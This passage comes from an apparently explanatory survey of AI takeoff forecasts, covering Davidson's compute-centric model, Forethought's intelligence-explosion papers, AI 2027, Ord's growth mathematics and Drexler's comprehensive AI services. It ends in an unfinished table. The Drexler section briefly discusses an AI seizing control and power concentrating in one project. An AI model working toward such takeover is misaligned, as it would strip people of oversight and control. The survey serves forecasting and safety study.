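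The evidence for the size of the gap is indirect. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about a 100,000-fold increase. Brain sizes suggest a much smaller gap, of only 10- to 100-fold. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points, so by a bold extrapolation a brain ten times as large would add 120 points. The gap might also be small because companies have to rearrange work before AI can take over part of a job, and an AI that can readily do part of it may be almost good enough to do all of it.

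How fast AI crosses the gap depends on three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = efficiency of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expects investment to speed up once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, a point he calls "wake-up". From then on, human inputs to software research grow by about 25% a year and those to hardware research by about 17%. Each year, developers also triple the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run, until they reach a limit. Even without help from AI, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to cross.

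### How automation shortens the crossing

As effective compute rises, AI can take over more tasks, including research on algorithms and chips. Suppose it takes over half the tasks in some field of research. People can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. If AI keeps pace on its own half, total output doubles. Running more AIs raises output further, up to a limit that depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything up. Leaving machinery aside, Davidson's best guess is that automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies output by between

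1 ÷ (1 − f) and 1 ÷ (1 − f)^3

Automating half the tasks therefore raises output between two- and eightfold, and automating three-quarters raises it between four- and 64-fold.

Faster research improves algorithms and chips. Developers can then run more copies of their existing AI and train more capable AI, which automates more tasks. The wider economy adds another feedback loop, because higher output pays for more chips.

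These loops start to matter well before full automation. In a simple version of the model, AI's contribution to the growth of research inputs is the fraction of tasks it does multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows by 100% a year, AI that does a quarter of the tasks adds 25 percentage points, as much as the growth in human inputs to software research. Davidson thought AI would have to do closer to 35% of the tasks to add that much, because the tasks it can't do would limit its contribution.

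A toy calculation in the summary that Open Philanthropy published roughly shows the overall effect of AI's help. In it, x is the distance left to full automation, which falls from 1 to 0. Without help from AI, x falls by one unit per unit of time, so the last 0.8 of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. If AI's help makes the speed 1/x, the same distance takes 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times as fast. The full simulation gives a similar speed-up.

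Davidson reached his estimate of about three years in several steps.

| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic, with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full simulation, with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full simulation, with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | 4 years |
| The same, allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

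The fourth step is shorter partly because Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold.

### How long takeoff lasts

The final results come from 10,000 simulations. The table shows the range that contains the middle 80% of outcomes, assuming full automation happens by 2100.

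| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulations | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Simulations in which AGI is easier to train (median 10^31 operations) | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Davidson's own estimate | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |

Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the same measure, a small difference compared with the width of these ranges.

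The computing power needed to train AGI affects the result most, followed by the size of the gap. If AGI is easy to train, the gap can't be very large, because it can't exceed the distance between today's AI and AGI. Developers would then also be likely to have more room to increase the share of the world's chips used in a single training run. In the simulations, most takeoffs of less than a year either combine a small gap with a rapid increase in that share or begin when AI has already automated much of AI research. The next most important inputs are how much doubling the number of researchers speeds up research and how much algorithms improve with more research.

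The model also implies that, if the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because AI that can speed up research arrives earlier.

### What happens to world output

Epoch AI's *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a median of 2.4 years for annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%, and the middle 80% of results range from 0.7 to 12.2 years. Davidson chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate of about 3%, and 20% because he expected people to struggle to keep up with change at that pace. He warns that the simulated growth is probably too fast, because the model assumes companies put new AI to work immediately.

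He also estimated how sharply growth would accelerate from one doubling of output to the next. He expected the doubling time to fall by a factor of three or four a couple of times, then by a factor of slightly less than two at each later step. He gave more than a 20% chance to it falling by a factor of more than eight in some step, but also found it plausible that the factor would stay below two in every step.

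In 74% of the main simulations, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, which is Christiano's test. Only 47% have an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, although Christiano presented the two conditions as similar. This fits Davidson's guess that the sharpest steps come first. When AGI is easier to train, the figures fall to 49% and 32%.

Physical capital limits how much output cognitive labour can add. Building a house, for example, takes materials and machinery that thinking cannot fully replace. Davidson estimated in his main report that unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output about fourfold if technology and capital stayed fixed. In the summary he put the increase at about sixfold, which he called a "wild guess". He thought hardware research could speed up about a hundredfold under the same conditions, so capital might hold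 back the economy long before it held back AI development.

Once output reaches this limit, it can grow only as fast as capital and technology allow. In the simulation, many decades pass before physical capital doubles every year. Davidson considered this unrealistic because he had left out AI's effect on research outside software and chips. He expected billions of AGIs to take far less time than that to design robot factories that could copy themselves within a year.

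### Continuity goes in and speed comes out

The model can't show whether AI progress will be continuous, because Davidson assumed that it would be. The share of tasks AI can perform rises smoothly with effective compute. The only abrupt change comes at wake-up, when investment starts growing faster, but this doesn't make capability jump.

Smooth progress in the model can still look like a jump to someone who expects the old trend to continue. In the median simulation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. A year at the faster rate would bring five doublings, or 14.5 years of progress at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a jump of 13.5 years over the old trend.

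Davidson considered true jumps separately and put the chance of a substantial one around human level at about 6%. He started with the share of trends in which AI Impacts had found jumps, which was about half. He divided this by four because the researchers had gone looking for jumps, and by four again because general intelligence is broad and recent AI progress had been smooth. That left about 3%, which he doubled in response to an argument from Nate Soares. These adjustments are largely guesswork, but the possibility of a jump is the main reason his probability of a takeoff of less than a year is about ten percentage points higher than in the simulations.

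The model provides even less information about locality. It includes the largest training run and the world economy, but no competing companies or countries. A few years after wake-up, the largest run uses about 10% of the world's computing power, which suggests a very large project but doesn't show who controls it or how close its rivals are. Davidson argues separately from the model that a faster takeoff would leave fewer leading actors, because progress would have less time to spread.

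### Inputs that are now out of date

Several of the model's 2023 inputs are now out of date. Davidson wrote that nobody could spend $100 billion on AI chips at the time, since the chipmaker Nvidia had earned only about $10 billion from data centres in 2022. Nvidia now earns several times that amount from data centres in a single quarter.

The median simulation put wake-up in 2036, with only about a 10% chance that it would happen before mid-2026. It also put AI's ability to automate 20% of AI research in 2036, but AI companies already delegate much of that work to their models. Davidson's figure for the largest training run and his estimate that AI could automate less than 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks are also out of date.

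Updating these inputs wouldn't necessarily make takeoff shorter. If AI has advanced faster because AGI is easier to train than Davidson thought, the model predicts a faster takeoff. But early investment leaves less room for growth later. Davidson estimated that in 2023 developers had room to increase the largest training run's share of the world's computing power by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 they would have room for a factor of only 10 to 100. If that increase happens before AI can automate 20% of tasks, it can't speed up the period from 20% to 100%.

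### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI later built *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy that also links investment to effective compute and effective compute to automation. It replaces Davidson's wake-up with an imaginary planner who chooses how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. The planner's goal is to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. Expanding production quickly costs extra, so investment can't rise without limit as soon as AI looks profitable.

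Like Davidson's model, GATE assumes continuity and calculates speed. AI automates tasks gradually as effective compute increases, and the pace depends on values that users choose, such as the requirements for full automation and the cost of rapid investment. In the basic version, the planner knows the future perfectly. An optional version makes investors uncertain about how much automation more computing power will bring and lets them learn from results. Epoch AI expects this to lead to more moderate investment and slower automation.

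GATE does not address locality. Epoch AI used a single planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", so the model has no leading company whose advantage could grow or shrink. GATE models investment more realistically than Davidson's model does, but both leave out AI's effect on technology outside AI, which probably makes their projected long-run growth too slow.

### Criticisms and replies

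In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft praises the analysis but doubts that effective compute can represent every important advance. The reviewer compares the project to an attempt in 1750 to forecast the industrial revolution without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer's example is prompting language models to reason step by step, which seemed to bring a new kind of ability. In the reviewer's view, a few more such tricks might lead to AGI much sooner than Davidson's model predicts.

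Better algorithms may also help more in larger training runs. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, gain more from additional computing power than the LSTM networks that preceded them. The reviewer calculates that a model like Davidson's could underestimate the benefit of one such change about 150-fold between runs of 10^24 and 10^36 operations. Epoch AI acknowledges the same weakness in GATE. Davidson says his framework covers improvements to existing methods but not a new paradigm, so its three-year median is no evidence against a sudden breakthrough.

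The reviewer's other main criticism suggests a slower takeoff. Davidson estimated the gap partly from evidence about how AI improves within a single field, but the gap depends on how much harder some kinds of work are than others. AI overtook people in certain fields before it could do anything useful in others. Some of the evidence also gives only a minimum. If one comparison shows that the gap is at least a hundredfold and another that it is at least 10,000-fold, the second sets the minimum, and averaging them underestimates the gap. Davidson's point about the difficulty of automating only part of a job is a reason to expect a smaller gap, but it doesn't justify the averaging.

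The shape of the automation curve is another weakness. Davidson set the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20%, measured in factors of ten of effective compute, at half the distance from 20% to 100%. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more effective compute than expected but leaves the 20% requirement alone. The distance above 20% grows from four factors of ten to seven, so the distance below 20% grows from two to three and a half. The easiest tasks then become about 30 times easier to automate for no good reason. Davidson says his best guess was that the two distances are about equal. He chose a shorter distance below 20% because a longer one would have implied, in some scenarios, that the AI of the time could already do far more than it did.

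Davidson has better answers to some objections from history. One objection is that people have automated most of the work of 1700 without an economic explosion. He answers that this took centuries. Automating 90% of tasks raises output per person at least tenfold, provided that machines keep up with the remaining workers. A tenfold rise over 300 years is growth of about 0.8% a year, while over ten years it is about 26%. Another objection is that AI took decades to get from amateur to champion level in chess and Go. Davidson replies that the range among paid professionals is narrower, and that those programs had neither rapidly growing investment nor AI systems doing research to improve them.

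The model's lack of delays is harder to defend. The reviewer noted that growth can't keep accelerating towards infinity if every improvement takes some minimum time to put into use. Davidson expected short delays in AI research and chip production, where companies don't have to win over customers and face fewer regulations. He also lengthened his estimates by about 30% to allow for delays and work such as gathering data.

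### Davidson's placement

On continuity, Davidson in 2023 expected smooth progress, with about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around human level. On speed, his median of three years covers the period before AGI, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. He expected the transition from AGI to superintelligence, which is closer to Bostrom's interval, to take less than a year. That would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, or possibly a fast one. On locality, he thought a faster takeoff would favour concentration but did not estimate how large a lead any project would have. His work from 2025 on examines more closely what happens once AI does the AI research.

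## Kokotajlo, Forethought and Ord: when AI does the AI research

Davidson's 2023 model mostly concerns the period when people and AI share the work of improving AI. Since then, he and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have studied what happens once AI does all of it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have also modelled this stage, and the philosopher Toby Ord has examined the mathematics behind it. The takeoff they describe could be smooth, fast and local at the same time, because AI could improve in many small steps, within months, on computers that one company already owns.

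### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways better AI could lead to still better AI. AI could improve AI software, which includes training algorithms, data and everything else apart from the chips. It could design better chips. With the help of robots, it could also build more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

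The software loop is the fastest. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning or other changes after training take much less time. Once a better chip design goes into production, factories need many months to make enough chips to matter. New chip factories take years to build.

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over the work in the same order. AI companies can watch their own programmers and researchers and generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that researchers pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

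They define a "sudden" transition as a quick change from human-driven to AI-driven progress. The transition begins when 1% more AI labour speeds up research more than a tenth as much as 1% more human labour would, and ends when that fraction passes nine-tenths. They call these thresholds arbitrary and think the change could take anywhere from months to decades, with the pace of progress rising twofold or a hundredfold during it. On a literal reading, the transition ends when extra AIs are almost as useful as extra people, so superintelligence could still be a long way off after a sudden transition.

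They think Bostrom's takeoff of minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and models take months to train. What happens over those months depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

### Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

More AI researchers can do more work, but the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare these effects using the return to research, which is the number of times research output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. For software, output doubles when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many AIs on the same chips.

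Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give an example with a return of 3. Total effort then has to grow by 26% to double the software, so each doubling takes 26% more work than the one before. But there are twice as many AI researchers to do that work, so it takes only 63% as long. In general,

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1 ÷ return) ÷ 2

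The table applies this formula to a case where the first doubling takes a month, the number of chips stays fixed and the AIs never duplicate one another's work.

| Return to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 3.7 doublings in the first year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 5.5 doublings in the first year |
| 1 | The same | 12 doublings in the first year |
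| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | No limit to growth within 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | No limit to growth within 3.4 months |

In reality, physical limits would lower the return and stop the growth in the last two rows. Progress could still be worryingly fast in the rows below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI has recently improved by around six doublings a year, including gains from more and better chips. With a return of 0.7, AI that could already do all AI research would improve almost that much in a year from software alone, before slowing down.

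The best evidence on software comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate of the return was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. All these figures measure efficiency and leave out improvements that let AI do something new. Counting those would raise the return. The figures also rely on rough substitutes for research effort, such as the number of people publishing in a field.

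Eth and Davidson's best guess from this evidence was a return of about 1 to 4, before they adjusted it for a shortage of computing power.

### When experiments need scarce computing power

The evidence comes from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. If that growth caused most of the improvement in algorithms, then millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might achieve little, because they would have plenty of ideas but wait a long time to test them.

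Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need. If a system like GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by finding bugs beforehand, choosing the most promising ideas and stopping a run as soon as the answer was clear. They could favour work that needs little computing power, such as improving prompts and tools. Small experiments can be informative too, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

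The argument that experiments will need less computing power as algorithms improve works only if useful experiments stay the same size. Suppose a useful experiment always takes 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. A company could then use all its chips for either one large run or a hundred experiments, however efficient its algorithms become. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments on systems the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about a system many generations later. They also point out that researchers may have found easy improvements each time computers reached a new scale, and that this would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed.

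They therefore lowered their estimate of the return to between 0.5 and 2. Assuming fixed hardware and no human obstacles, they gave a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up through software alone. The objection seems strong enough to leave the outcome uncertain, but it is much weaker against an explosion that also involves chips.

### How far progress could go, and who would control it

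When several loops run at once, their returns add up. For chip design, Davidson and colleagues start with a historical return of about 5 on all research spending. They reduce it to 3 because only part of that spending pays for thinking, then double it because better chips also let developers train more capable AI. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, they estimate a return of about 4, or somewhat less if chips are approaching the limits of current technology. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so any improvement in the robots should push the return above 1.

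Their odds are more cautious than these figures suggest. They give the chip design loop about a 65% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, and the chip production loop about 80%. Giving a 35% chance that the return is below the threshold, when the estimate of 4 is far above it, implies that they are very unsure of the estimate. The table gives their odds for each type of explosion and how much effective compute might grow before it reaches physical limits.

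| Loops involved | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible increase in effective compute | Who would have power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | 10^12-fold | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| Software and chip design | About 75% | 10^18-fold | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers |
| Software, chip design and chip production | About 90% | 10^23-fold | All of these, and much of heavy industry |

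The odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The estimated distances to physical limits are even more speculative. For the software estimate, for example, the authors assume that training an AI as capable as the best humans will take about 10^29 operations, compared with roughly 10^24 for a human's learning. Matching human efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement, and they guess that a further ten-million-fold improvement is possible.

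In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the return at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold increase. Replying to a reader, one author agreed that the simulations had used too narrow a range for the physical limits, and that a wider one would make really dramatic explosions more likely.

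Which feedback loop dominates also affects locality. A software explosion would probably happen in the United States, which has most of the chips and leading developers. Davidson and colleagues think power could end up with a single company if the explosion was large enough for the leader to pull very far ahead. An explosion that needed better chips would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands some power over its pace, because their companies make chips or the machines that produce them. If it also needed many new factories, countries that can build quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would be more likely to play a large part.

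The authors find three courses plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip design aren't enough to speed up progress, which starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates as chip production grows. In the bumpy one, a software explosion stalls after roughly a thousandfold improvement, and slower growth through chips follows. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months and helps to shorten the delays in making chips, so there is no noticeable pause. The bumpy course could change who is ahead, because a company that dominated the software explosion would then depend on suppliers in other countries, and its rivals would have time to catch up.

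### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a software explosion at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, where AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they had accepted a less likely story so that they could make detailed, specific claims.

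AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, replaced the calculations behind the scenario. It follows AI through five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all of an AI company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all of its human researchers as well |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and its median researcher |
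| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The model separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In its forecast, AI that codes faster lets a company set up experiments sooner, but the company eventually runs short of computing power to run them. From then on, better coding helps less and less, while better taste still gets more out of each experiment.

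The fastest takeoffs usually depend on what the forecasters call a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last. This happens in 38% of the simulations, but not with Lifland's median settings, under which each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. The difference comes mostly from the newer model's lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The evidence for this influential estimate is indirect, because the forecasters based it on how fast AI had passed through the human range on various other measures.

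A takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the model includes growth in computing power. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three. The model's own estimates were 26% and 43%. He raised the second figure by 17 percentage points mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. His median was therefore between one and three years, longer than the one-year median he and Kokotajlo had published in April for a similar interval.

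Kokotajlo described his view of takeoff as similar to Lifland's, apart from their different settings, and he also moved some probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones. He was less sure of the model's finding that earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. He suggested that if AI takes longer to arrive, enough computing power may have accumulated by then to make takeoff extremely fast.

In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland again expected takeoff to go faster than the model predicted. Their co-author Brendan Halstead worried that a simplified model might miss some delays, and gave a 25% chance that such a bottleneck would prevent a takeoff of under six months.

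Their dates for the intelligence explosion have moved more than their estimates of its duration, and an earlier date doesn't by itself imply a shorter explosion. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. METR then reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

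### Smooth capability and a fast economic takeoff

Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't require a jump in capability, but the takeoff he describes would probably count as fast by Christiano's test, under which a takeoff is slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose output grows by 3% a year until the Automated Coder arrives, superintelligence follows a year later, and the economy then starts doubling annually. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to grow by 83% in the year between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. If that period lasted three years, output would have to grow by about 25% in each of them.

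For the first year, AI may mostly improve AI inside one company, with little effect on world output. This fits Kokotajlo's earlier argument that output may change too late to give much warning. His range also includes slower takeoffs, which would leave more time for AI to change other businesses.

### Ord on growth to infinity

Models in which capability reaches infinity are unrealistic, but they are useful for finding out what drives an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, his August 2026 paper, Ord asks what growth of this kind would take. He starts from the equation for AI feedback introduced earlier:

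dA/dt = kA^r

More generally, if capability, A, grows at a rate f(A), a small gain dA takes dA ÷ f(A) units of time. Adding up all the gains from a starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. When k and A₀ are both 1 and r is above 1, the total is 1 ÷ (r − 1), which is one unit of time if r is 2 and ten units if r is 1.1. If r is 1 or less, the total is infinite and capability never reaches infinity.

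Ord's r is a different number from the return to research, for which Davidson and his colleagues use the same letter. The connection comes from a standard growth equation, in which

dA/dt is proportional to L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI, L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling its efficiency also doubles L. Ord's r is then 1 + λ − β, and the return to research is λ ÷ β. Both are greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. A shortage of computing power for experiments would lower λ, since extra researchers would help less.

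The equation with a power of A gives the impression that any growth faster than exponential must lead to infinity. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. The solution is A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. Starting from about 2.7, A reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. It outgrows every exponential curve but is finite on any given date. Among smooth equations, only a narrow range of cases falls between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

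They become much more common once the model includes the time each trip round the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. An AI has to design and train its successor before the successor can start work, so improvement comes in separate rounds. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and each round adds A². The smooth version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time. With separate rounds, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round takes three months, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so capability stays finite.

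Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if the total length of all the rounds is finite and capability would eventually pass every level. Adding 1 to capability in each round is therefore enough if the total length is finite, but even enormous gains per round aren't enough if it is infinite.

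This matters for the argument that slow training won't prevent a software explosion. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Ord accepts the arithmetic but thinks it highly unlikely that the time each generation takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can redesign the tools around a model within seconds, but he expects such changes to eventually stop helping unless the model itself also improves.

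Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over from people, then settle into a very fast exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit. Progress could still be fast and dangerous without the point at infinity. In the example with three-month rounds, capability rises 1,806-fold in a year. He also notes that a tenfold speed-up in AI research would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

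It would be hard to tell which kind of growth was under way. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, the trend would be faster than exponential, but continuing it would never lead to infinity. The choice of measure makes it harder to tell. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, could become infinite because AI stopped making mistakes on the kind of tasks METR tests, even if AI was still worse than people at other things. The AI Futures Project originally relied on this measure to predict an Automated Coder, but by mid-2026 its forecasters gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

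### Where each author stands

Kokotajlo expects capability to rise smoothly but very fast. His and Lifland's estimates of the time from automated coding to superintelligence would usually make this a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. On locality, Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in AI 2027. AI 2027 put China's best models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and in mid-2026 the AI Futures Project judged this basically right, citing an estimate of about seven months. A gap of that size could still matter a lot if takeoff lasted only a year.

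Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought don't rely on jumps, and Eth and Davidson explicitly describe an explosion built from ordinary software improvements. They give no single figure for its speed because that depends on which feedback loop drives it. A software explosion could take months, while one that depended on chip factories would start slowly but could still become extremely fast. They expect power to be most concentrated if software improvements are enough, and most widely spread if the explosion needs new factories.

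Ord treats improvement as a series of steps, which may look smooth from a distance if the steps are short. He warns that faster AI research could mean larger jumps in capability between releases, so a steep but continuous process might look like a series of jumps to the public. He doesn't forecast how long takeoff will last. On locality, he thinks recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that one project wins outright, but he gives no probability.

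## Drexler and "normal technology": gradual and widely spread change

*AI 2027* sets its intelligence explosion inside one company. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, also expects AI to take over AI research, but he doubts that any single system will be central. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the world over decades, even if the technology improves quickly. Both views differ greatly from Yudkowsky's foom, but only Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow change.

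### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals. Most AI at the time did a particular job for somebody, such as translating a text or recognising a face. He called these jobs services, and he expected them to multiply until they covered nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. He named the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS). General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection, much as an aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner although none of its employees could do it alone.

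Drexler argues for recursive improvement on the grounds that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate the tasks people still do in AI research. These include designing chips, building benchmarks and searching for better network designs, and none of them needs a system that can do everything or that rewrites itself. The feedback loop runs through the whole field, because one program can help to produce a better version of another, and developers then test that version and release it as a fixed product.

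Drexler used the same reasoning against foom. He argued that an AI able to rebuild itself would have to be very good at developing AI, and would become so before it had the broader skills needed to seize control. Its owners could use it for ordinary research first, and Drexler saw no good reason to build it into a self-contained agent. This argument assumes that the time between the two stages is long enough for people to benefit from the first, which Yudkowsky doubts.

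Drexler's model allows fast progress. He assumes no particular pace or order for the automation of research, and he wrote that AI development could reach a pace with "no obvious limits". He didn't expect human oversight to slow it much, because people would supervise applications while basic research on algorithms ran largely without them. He also estimated that a machine performing 10^15 operations a second would probably exceed the basic capacity of the human brain, and thought that such hardware was already affordable. He warned that if the hardware is ready before the software, the potential for swift change will be unprecedented. He gives no dates, however, and a commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* observes that he has almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive.

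Drexler is clearer about continuity. He thought the path to comprehensive services needed no technological discontinuities, and that simpler systems would come before any very capable one, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones did and low-power nuclear reactions preceded nuclear explosions. Yudkowsky and Soares use a nuclear pile to make nearly the opposite point, that a smooth change can cross a threshold with completely different consequences. The two points are compatible, and together they leave open how much developers will learn from the weaker systems and whether there will be time to use what they learn.

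### Many services, possibly one owner

Drexler expected the ability to do AI research to be widespread, and he found it hard to imagine one "box" containing more AI capability than the rest of the world. Hanson reached a similar conclusion from trade and copying, while Drexler relied more on the variety of tools and applications involved in AI development.

However, even if research is divided among thousands of specialised services, a single company could run them all in its own data centres, so a takeoff without a central agent could still be local. Drexler acknowledged that if progress accelerated steeply and depended on proprietary tools, wide gaps could open between competing groups and leave the strongest capabilities with one leader.

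He also warned against confusing "supercapabilities" with "superpowers". Bostrom had used "superpower" for an ability in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of the world combined, so only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards. If ten countries had AI that could break into any computer built in 2019, each would have a supercapability, but none would have a superpower. Whether a fast takeoff leads to domination therefore depends on how evenly the new capabilities spread, as well as how advanced they are.

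### What language models changed

Large language models (LLMs) don't fit Drexler's view well because one system can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review of his own report, he admitted that he had envisioned specialised systems. He had also argued that general agents would be more complex to build than services, but he conceded that LLMs undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". General agents seemed easier to develop than he had thought, and he expected people to build them.

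Drexler's defence is that a general model makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt it to a particular job with further training or a set of instructions, and a complex product may combine several models. This describes many AI products reasonably well, but it supports his original account less than it may seem to. If the same general system does most of the research tasks, whoever controls that system controls much of the feedback loop.

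Buyers who want to make money or win a war may also prefer an AI that pursues a broad goal with little supervision. Drexler expected people to hand over fast tactical decisions but keep the strategic ones, where speed matters less and they can judge an AI's advice. His expectation is plausible if people have time to judge that advice, but less so if their rivals stop waiting for human approval. Even in 2019, he thought somebody would probably build general agents unless others prevented it. He hoped powerful security services would exist by then and could contain such agents.

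These objections are about structure and locality. They give no reason to expect a slower takeoff than Drexler's model allows, and a general system that is good at AI research might well make takeoff faster.

### Why adoption could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, because methods, applications and adoption each move on a different timescale. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. The third column of the table draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's later explanations.

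| Stage | Narayanan's example | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
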